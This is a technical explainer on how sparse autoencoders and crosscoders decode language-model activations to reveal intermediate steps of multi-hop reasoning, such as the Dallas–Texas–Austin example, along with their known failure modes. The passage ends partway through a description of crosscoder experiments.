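# Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders for decoding language-model activations during reasoning

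## Activations, features and steps of inference

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders are tools for reading the internal state of a language model, a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. To produce an answer, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder rewrites one such list as a short list of active features, many of which people can name ("Texas", or "about to name a capital"). A crosscoder uses a single set of features for several places in a model, or for several models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation, use both tools to find out how a model reached an answer. The answer alone doesn't show this, because a model can be right by working through the steps or by having seen much the same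 sentence in training.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Almost all large language models are transformers, and one prompt can illustrate how they work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin".

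The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It then looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector for "is" contains no information about Dallas or capitals.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length.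 According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream of one token after *L* layers is

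*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(*L*) + MLP(*L*)]

where *h*(0) is the vector that the model looked up at the start. An activation is the vector of numbers at one layer for one token, here the value of this sum partway up the stack. After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by the "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A further function turns the scores into probabilities. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and it yields one new token.

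Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer without any layers could only guess which token usually follows the current one, the way "Obama" often follows "Barack". That guess would be useless at "is", so attention has to bring in information from "Dallas" and "capital", and the layers have to turn it into "Austin". Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can at least ask how much each part contributed.

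### Neurons, superposition and directions

Language models rarely have a dedicated neuron that is active whenever a concept such as "Texas" is relevant. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An earlier example, from an image model, is a neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and because of them, a list of active neurons gives very little information about what the model is computing.

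The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by having features share dimensions. There is certainly pressure to share dimensions in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have had to pass their outputs through the stream.

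Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition does occur in very small networks. They trained networks to squeeze a list *x* of feature values into a shorter vector *h* and then recover the list:

*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, *b* is a learned offset, and each column of *W* is one feature's direction in the smaller space. The network kept only as many features as it had dimensions when features were active most of the time, but it kept more when each was rarely active, in directions that were no longer at right angles.

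Packing more features than dimensions works only if features are rarely active together. For example, five features can be spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours appear to be active at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees). An offset of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes this false signal. But if the features on both sides of a third are active together, the third appears to be active at 0.62, and the offset only reduces this to 0.31. In large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can become polysemantic without it.

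If concepts don't have neurons of their own, the usual proposal is that they have directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Applied to a whole activation, the idea is that

*h* ≈ *α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + *α*₃*φ*₃ + …

where each *φ* is a fixed direction and each *α* is how strongly that direction is present on this token. A feature, then, is one direction together with its strength. Directions suit the residual stream particularly well, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning.

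The hypothesis has a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, and a weak version, in which they describe some concepts. Barez and colleagues cite plenty of evidence for the weak version, along with several counterexamples, and treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings. The approximation is useful because, if "Texas" has a direction, a researcher can measure and change it in the Dallas prompt. However, nobody has a list of the directions in advance.

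### Kinds of inference

Getting from Dallas to Austin takes two facts: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Multi-hop inference means answering by chaining facts in this way, where the answer to one step is the input to the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write each step as a function that takes one entity to another:

*e*(*i*+1) = *r*(*i*)(*e*(*i*)), for *i* = 0, …, *k*−1

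With *k* = 2, *e*(0) is Dallas, *r*(0) is "the state containing", *e*(1) is Texas, *r*(1) is "the capital of" and *e*(2) is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the prompt never states. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

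If "Dallas" and "Austin" occur together often enough in training, a model may learn a direct association between them and reach the right answer without the bridge, Texas. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, collects a good deal of evidence that models use such shortcuts.

Chaining known facts is a form of deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, all Texan cities are in the United States and Dallas is a Texan city, so Dallas is in the United States. Induction generalises from cases. Every summer on record in Dallas has been hot, so the next one will be too. Abduction infers a possible explanation for an observation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, gives the example of inferring from a browser error that the Wi-Fi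 may be down.

They define abductive inference as two stages. In hypothesis generation, the reasoner comes up with possible explanations for an observation. If a web page won't load, for example, the Wi-Fi or the website might be down, or someone might have unplugged the router. In hypothesis selection, the reasoner compares these explanations, perhaps by how simple they are or how well they fit with everything else, and chooses the best. If a phone on the same Wi-Fi loads other pages, the website is the more likely cause. The definition combines two older ideas. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who gave abduction its logical form, is usually read as describing how hypotheses are generated, while Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation" of 1965 is mainly about choosing among them.

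Abductive and inductive conclusions both go beyond their premises, and new information can overturn either. Philosophers still dispute whether one is a special case of the other. Abduction is particularly difficult to study inside a model because an abductive question may have several candidate explanations to look for, whereas a two-hop question has one bridge entity. The candidates the model rejected matter as much as the chosen one, because a model that goes straight to a familiar explanation has not selected among alternatives.

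### Inside a forward pass or on the page

A model can carry out any of these inferences within a single forward pass, outputting "Austin" without writing any intermediate steps. It can also write the steps first in a chain of thought, such as "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin."

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a later layer. Pan and colleagues review theoretical and experimental work suggesting that this depth limits how many steps a model can chain without writing them down. Writing the steps out as a chain of thought gets around the limit, because every written token becomes input for the next forward pass. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers therefore have to check a chain of thought against the activations, whereas within a single forward pass they first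 have to find the steps.

### Reading activations and changing them

Five techniques are very common in this research. Probes and the logit lens only read activations. Suppression, steering and swapping are interventions, which change something during a run to see how that affects later computation.

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label they chose in advance.
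- The logit lens multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.
- Suppression lowers a feature's strength, to zero or to a negative multiple of what it was.
- Steering adds a feature's direction, times a chosen strength, to the activation in order to push the model's behaviour.
- Swapping suppresses one feature and puts another in its place, such as California for Texas.

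### When a tool has revealed a step

Researchers have no agreed test for whether a tool has revealed a step of inference. Barez and colleagues complain that different methods use incompatible metrics, and they propose grading all methods on the same five dimensions, including stability and causal validity. Four conditions are a reasonable standard for the narrower claim that a model took a particular step.

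A feature for the intermediate result should be active before the answer. In the Dallas prompt, a Texas feature should appear at an earlier layer than any representation of Austin; in a chain of thought, it can also appear at an earlier token. If Texas appears only afterwards, the model may have taken the shortcut and activated Texas as an association. This order is less reliable in longer chains. Liu and colleagues tested questions of up to four hops with Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt and has the model express it in words. On two-hop questions, they never saw the answer before the bridge entity, which is the intermediate result. On four-hop questions, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the subject token only from layer 5.6. The order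 was the same after they filtered out noisy readings. They interpret this as early layers recalling many related facts at once and later layers selecting among them.

The feature's label also has to fit new inputs. People usually label a feature by looking at texts on which it is active, and a few dozen texts can suggest a label that is too narrow or wrong. A feature labeled "Texas" may respond to every place in the American South. Bricken and colleagues ask that a description make sense on a diverse dataset, including examples written to break it, and that the feature's effects on later layers match the description.

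Changing a feature should also change the answer in the way the feature's label predicts. An activation can contain information that no later layer uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Yang and colleagues tested 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts, using a score based on the logit lens to measure internal recall of the bridge entity. Changing a prompt so that it described that entity ("the singer of 'Superstition'" in place of "the singer of 'Thriller'") increased recall about 70% of the time. Increasing recall brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when asked about the entity by name, but only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews research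 suggesting that models often retrieve the right bridge entity but then fail to use it in higher layers.

An intervention is most convincing when it tests a specific prediction made in advance. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels before measuring any effects, and when they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer became Sacramento. An intervention that only ruins the answer is much weaker evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network can do that. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing its effect with that of removing random components of the same size. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

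Finally, surface wording must not explain the feature's activity. The word "Dallas" may well activate a Texas feature in any sentence, even one that doesn't require identifying the state. To rule this out, researchers can rephrase the question without such words and check that the feature stays active. They can also keep the words but remove the need for the inference, and check that the activity drops. The risk is greater with written reasoning because it has its own vocabulary. For example, a feature that responds to the word "therefore" would be active throughout most written deductions without contributing to them.

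## How a sparse autoencoder breaks one layer's activations into features

Researchers must find a Texas feature's direction before they can suppress the feature or swap it for California. If they already know to look for Texas, a probe is often simpler. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone choosing the concepts in advance, which helps when the intermediate steps are unknown. An SAE is a small neural network, separate from the language model, that researchers train on activations from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.

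### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *f* of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activation, *h*′:

*f* = *σ*(*Eh* + *b*)

*h*′ = *Df* + *c* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and *σ* is a function that sets low scores to zero. Each column *d* of *D* is one feature's decoder direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations have the form shown in the second line.

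To undo superposition, an SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, showing that a long list of values can be recovered from a shorter vector under certain conditions if only a few of the values are nonzero at once. Without that sparsity, the problem would be like solving for ten unknowns with five equations, which generally has no unique solution.

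Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small:

*L* = ‖*h* − *h*′‖² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the active features fail to rebuild. *S* measures how heavily the SAE uses its features, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Early SAEs for language models used L1, the sum of the feature strengths, for *S*. L0, the number of features active on a token, is the more obvious choice, but this count stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it can't guide a training process that works by making small changes.

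The L1 penalty can favor using one feature over two that rebuild an activation equally well. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and an SAE had no offsets and three features, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), where the feature values have an L1 norm of 7, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), where the L1 norm is 5. Neither leaves any reconstruction error, so the loss is lower with the third feature alone.

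The comparison is fair only because all three directions have length 1. If the third were ten times as long, a strength of 0.5 would produce the same vector, and the penalty would fall from 5 to 0.5 even though just as many features would be active. According to Barez and colleagues, developers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1 to prevent this.

The L1 penalty also makes strengths too low, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With *λ* = 1 and the third feature at strength *z*, the loss is (5 − *z*)² + *z*. A perfect reconstruction, at *z* = 5, has a loss of 5. The minimum is at *z* = 4.5, where the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. The SAE rebuilds (2.7, 3.6), leaving a reconstruction error of (0.3, 0.4). Any feature that is active by itself loses the same half unit, so one that should have a strength of 0.4 drops to zero. The list could therefore miss a faint intermediate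 step.

### Sparsity without shrinkage

Newer SAEs mostly limit which features are active without changing their strengths. Suppose the encoder in the example compares the activation (3, 4) with the decoder's three directions, giving scores of 3, 4 and 5. ReLU keeps all three scores because they are positive, so the decoder produces (6, 8), twice the original activation. An SAE that combines ReLU with an L1 penalty therefore has to learn weights and offsets that keep redundant features at zero. For this activation, offsets of −3, −4 and −0.5 would give strengths of 0, 0 and 4.5.

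TopK keeps the *k* highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, it keeps the 5 in full, and the reconstruction is exact. However, TopK gives every token the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the last word of a difficult question. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and *k* = 64, it keeps the 64,000 highest scores in the batch, so one token might have 100 active features and another 20. After training, BatchTopK SAEs switch to a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

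JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold from the start. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. If every threshold were 4.5, scores of 3, 4 and 5 would become 0, 0 and 5. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on L0 itself. L0 gives training no useful gradient, so they used a "straight-through estimator", an approximate gradient that replaces the real one. They also set the sparsity of each SAE by choosing a target L0 and penalising the squared distance from it.

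No SAE variant is best for everything. JumpReLU has the best reported reconstruction at a given L0 but needs the most tuning. TopK is simple to use because the user sets *k* directly. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at the same L0 doesn't reliably make an SAE more useful for downstream tasks. McDougall and colleagues are now more excited about using SAEs to trace large circuits and debug strange behaviour than about new architectures.

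### From word vectors to Gemma Scope 2

Sparse coding is much older than large language models. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns, which resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Others later applied the idea to word vectors. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Faruqui and colleagues asked people to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. People were right 57% of the time with groups from ordinary word vectors and 71% with groups from sparse versions. By 2017, researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors.

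In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to the activations of small language models, as did Cunningham and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Both groups found features that were easier to interpret than individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

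Training SAEs on this scale takes a lot of compute, so some laboratories publish ready-made sets. Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and target L0s of 10 or 100. Each model also has residual-stream SAEs with up to a million features at four depths. To produce the set, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. Other sets include Llama Scope, for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

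### Measuring the reconstruction

With 256,000 features and an L0 of 100, fewer than one feature in 2,500 is active on a typical token. A lower L0 makes the list shorter and easier to read, but it generally leaves a larger reconstruction error. Researchers often report that error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean ‖*h* − *h*′‖² / mean ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. A second test inserts *h*′ into the forward pass in place of *h* and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. This test is important because even a small error may contain information that later layers need.

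A low FVU can be misleading. Many language models have "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, and these can dominate the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that reconstructs only that direction can have a very low FVU. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall, but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Most of the useful information about Dallas and Texas is presumably in those other directions.

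Some features are dead, meaning that they are never or almost never active (for example, on fewer than one token in 10,000) and contribute little or nothing to the reconstruction. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned SAE. Developers can reset them using activations that the SAE reconstructs poorly, or start with a weak sparsity penalty and raise it gradually. Other features are active on a large share of tokens, which usually makes them harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens by adding an extra penalty on frequently active features.

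None of these measures tests whether features correspond to concepts. SAEBench, the standard benchmark, has several tests that come closer. One measures how well a single feature detects a concept chosen in advance. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without altering others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens of activations. Reconstruction was often close to its final quality with far less than the full data. Scores on several of the other tests rose and fell irregularly as the data increased, so good reconstruction is weak evidence of good scores on those tests.

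### How features get their labels

An SAE's features are numbered, and people have to work out what each one represents, usually from the texts that activate it. McDougall and colleagues automate this method. They show a language model texts that do and don't activate a feature and ask for an explanation. To test the explanation, they give it to the model with a shuffled list of texts and ask which ones activate the feature. Rarely active features tended to score better on this test.

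A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, but the feature may not reflect anything the language model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores don't distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. The scores also don't show how the feature affects later computation. A feature that is active on texts about Texas might help the model recall Austin, or it might only help it predict that the next word is "Rangers".

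The model's weights provide some of the missing evidence. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. Comparing its encoder direction with the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens tend to activate it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses both methods. For example, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B makes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" more likely.

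Not every feature has such a clear list of tokens. Liu and Deng counted a feature as "semantic" if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. By output weights, an average of 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed, with the lowest shares in the middle layers. These percentages depend on cutoffs that the researchers set using one reference layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed by output weights in the first layers, but more than half did in the last. The pattern was reversed for input weights. A feature for an intermediate step may therefore have no clear list of tokens by either input or output weights, particularly if it directs attention.

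They also tested whether the lists predict real effects. In each layer they examined, they took 100 semantic features and set each one to zero on the text that activated it most strongly. For comparison, they zeroed a feature of matching size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. Removing the semantic feature changed the predicted token's logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer and model, and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. This is good evidence that output weights can predict what a feature does when it is very active, though its effect at ordinary strengths could be much smaller.

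### Split, absorbed and curved concepts

Even well-labelled features may not match the concepts in a model's reasoning one for one. In feature splitting, a concept that has a single feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found a broad San Francisco feature in a smaller SAE, while their largest had separate features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Splitting can be useful, as when a feature for the word "bank" splits into one for river banks and one for investment banks. But it can also mislead a researcher testing whether a model used a concept. If an SAE had separate features for Texan cities, Texan politics and Texan sport, suppressing one of them might leave the answer unchanged even though the model used the concept of Texas.

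Absorption is worse for reading a model's inferences because it can make a step seem absent. A specific feature takes over from a general one, which then stays inactive on inputs where it should be active. Barez and colleagues give an example from Chanin and colleagues, who identified the problem. A feature for words that start with S may be inactive on "short" because a feature for "short" contains part of the "starts with S" direction.

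The two-dimensional example shows why sparsity encourages absorption. Let (1, 0) stand for "in Texas" and (0, 1) for "Dallas", and suppose the word "Dallas" always activates both, at strengths 3 and 4. Using two features gives an L1 penalty of 7 and an L0 count of 2. A single mixed feature, (0.6, 0.8), gives a penalty of 5 and a count of 1. The loss is therefore lower if the SAE's Dallas feature includes part of the Texas direction and its Texas feature is inactive on "Dallas". Someone reading the list of active features might conclude that the model had not represented Texas, although the Texas direction is still present in the activation and later layers can use it. Researchers detect absorption by comparing the feature with a probe for the same concept. If the probe responds strongly while the feature is inactive, and another active feature's direction overlaps with the probe's, absorption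 is the likely cause.

Other concepts, such as dates and colours, can lie along curves or surfaces in activation space instead of a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points spread around a circle. The SAEs "tiled" the circle, with each feature active on its own short arc, and adding features kept lowering the loss until there were dozens of them. If a model worked out a date by moving around such a circle, an SAE might show the arcs where it started and ended, but not the movement between them.

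Tiling could also use up features that an SAE needs for rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the *i*-th most common concept occurs with probability proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + *α*), and that the loss on a curved concept is *n* to the power −*β* when *n* features cover it. If *β* is smaller than *α*, tiling common curves more finely eventually reduces loss more than covering new concepts does, and the share of features that cover a new concept approaches zero as the SAE grows. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was curved, an SAE with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

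It is unclear whether real SAEs have this problem. When Michaud and colleagues used shapes whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile them, and adding features soon stopped helping. The researchers don't know which kind of shape is typical of language models.

### Is there a right set of features?

The features an SAE finds would be poor evidence about the language model if they depended mainly on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two SAEs for Llama-3-8B, identical except for their random starting point, shared only about 30% of their features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs do not find a "canonical" set of features, meaning a single correct list that every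 good SAE should find.

Insufficient training data is part of the explanation. Ghosh and colleagues matched features one to one between SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, requiring close agreement in both the encoder and the decoder. The share of features that matched rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, while reconstruction improved much less. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well long before its individual features stabilise. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whose work Delisle and Tan summarise, found that the stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. They also found that even when individual features fail to recur, the subspaces they span largely do, so two SAEs may describe the same part of activation space with different axes.

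Surprisingly, the most important features can be the least stable. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced the problem to the dominant direction that massive activations create. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strengths, so it doesn't favor any one way of rebuilding that direction. In the two-dimensional example, TopK with *k* = 2 allows either strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features or 5 on the third, since both reconstructions are exact, whereas an L1 penalty always selects the third feature.

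Experiments support this explanation. Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while changing L0 and reconstruction by less than 1%. SAEs that used ReLU and L1 alone had rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested, so the penalty that causes shrinkage also makes the top features more consistent between runs. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked well. Even then, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was so unstable but not why so many ordinary features differ between runs.

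Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the most developed case that a right set of features exists. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atoms" and prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. If the theory is right, much of the variation between SAEs arises because they have room for different numbers of atoms or were trained on data in which different atoms are common.

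They tested the theory with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search or comparison. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median share was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

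The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting should return once an SAE is large enough, and some did. In an SAE with 512 features, a feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 features, because more specific features had taken over, then rose to 95% with 131,072. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs have as many active features per text as the largest. They conclude that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting. If so, larger SAEs with a well-chosen L0 would lose fewer general features, such as the one for Texas.

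These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they may seem to. A match is easier to find in a larger SAE than in one of the same size because there are more candidates, and about 30% of the directions still failed to persist. Peng and colleagues also tested only finished embeddings of whole texts. They suggest the residual stream as a next step, where massive activations might cause problems that their experiments would not have shown.

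On either view, common concepts are the safest to rely on. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur between runs, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. A Texas feature is therefore more likely to be stable than a feature for an unusual explanation that appears once in a model's reasoning and is then rejected. Researchers can check this in Gemma 3, because Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with different random starting points for one combination of size and L0 at each of the four selected depths.

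## How a crosscoder finds features shared across layers

An SAE describes a single layer. If a representation of "Texas" forms at layer 10 and stays in the residual stream through layer 19, ten separately trained SAEs may each have a Texas feature, and a researcher has to discover that they represent the same concept. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of all ten layers from one set of features, so it can represent Texas with a single feature.

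### One concept in many layers

This kind of repetition is common because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted later activations from earlier ones in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, using only a matrix and an offset. These predictions explained a large fraction of the variance. SAEs trained separately on each layer therefore use many of their features to relearn the same information.

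*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers. The MLPs in the third and fourth of these layers combine them into feature 3, which then persists. In the Dallas prompt, features 1 and 2 might be "Texas" and "capital", and feature 3 "Austin". Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 features: five for Texas, five for capital and three for Austin. In a causal diagram, most of the arrows would only connect a feature to its copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would have three features, with arrows from the first two to the third.

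Several layers can also build a concept together. If a model has more layers than a computation needs, neighbouring MLPs can each do part of it almost in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and they designed crosscoders partly to undo it. An SAE trained on one MLP's output would capture only part of the computation's result.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix *E* and decoder matrix *D* for each of the *N* layers it covers, but it produces only one list *f* of feature strengths per token:

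*f* = ReLU(*E*(1)*h*(1) + *E*(2)*h*(2) + … + *E*(*N*)*h*(*N*) + *b*)

*h*′(*l*) = *D*(*l*)*f* + *c*(*l*), for each layer *l*

The symbols mean the same as for an SAE, with (*l*) marking the layer. A Texas feature has one strength per token, shared across all layers, but a different decoder direction *d*(*l*) at each layer. Two directions count as the same feature if they are active on the same tokens, even if they point differently.

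Training minimises the reconstruction error, added up over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ ‖*h*(*l*) − *h*′(*l*)‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢ(1)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(2)‖ + … + ‖*d*ᵢ(*N*)‖)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. A crosscoder's decoder directions can have any length, or norm, rather than a fixed length of 1, and a feature absent from a layer can have a norm of zero there. The penalty therefore has to include the norms as well as the strengths.

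Adding the decoder norms across layers gives a shared feature the same penalty as separate features. Suppose a Texas feature has a strength of 1 and a decoder norm of 1 in each of two layers. Its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2, which is also the total for two SAEs that each have a Texas feature. If the two directions were instead treated as one long vector, its norm would be √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The shared feature would then have a lower penalty than two separate ones without reconstructing either layer any better. Over 18 layers, its penalty would be 4.24 instead of 18. With a reduction this large, merging distinct concepts that often occur together could lower the crosscoder's training loss.

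The sum of norms has no such bias, but sharing still helps the crosscoder, because using one feature across several layers leaves other features free to represent something else. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint norm gives better reconstruction for a given number of active features across the whole model, so it may suit researchers who don't need to find layer-specific features. The same equations work with two models in place of two layers. According to a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, the sum then encourages features that belong to only one model, and the joint norm doesn't.

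### Which layers a feature reads and rebuilds

The crosscoder described so far is acausal. Its encoder reads every layer, so the reconstruction of layer 5 can depend on what the model computed at layer 15. Feature strengths are available only after the forward pass finishes. A researcher who wants to suppress a feature therefore has to run the model once to measure it and again to change it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a weakly causal design, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and helps reconstruct those at that layer and all later ones. A strictly causal crosscoder predicts only what the model computes after the point where the feature reads. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and later MLPs.

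Strictly causal crosscoders can't reproduce what attention does, because each feature is computed from one token's activations, while attention brings in information from other tokens. One solution is to record the attention weights for a particular prompt and hold them fixed, which makes the movement of information between tokens linear. Another is to use strictly causal features for MLP outputs and weakly causal ones for attention outputs.

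### Eighteen layers, one set of features

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether crosscoders find real cross-layer structure by training acausal crosscoders on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer model and comparing them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers contributed about equally to the loss.

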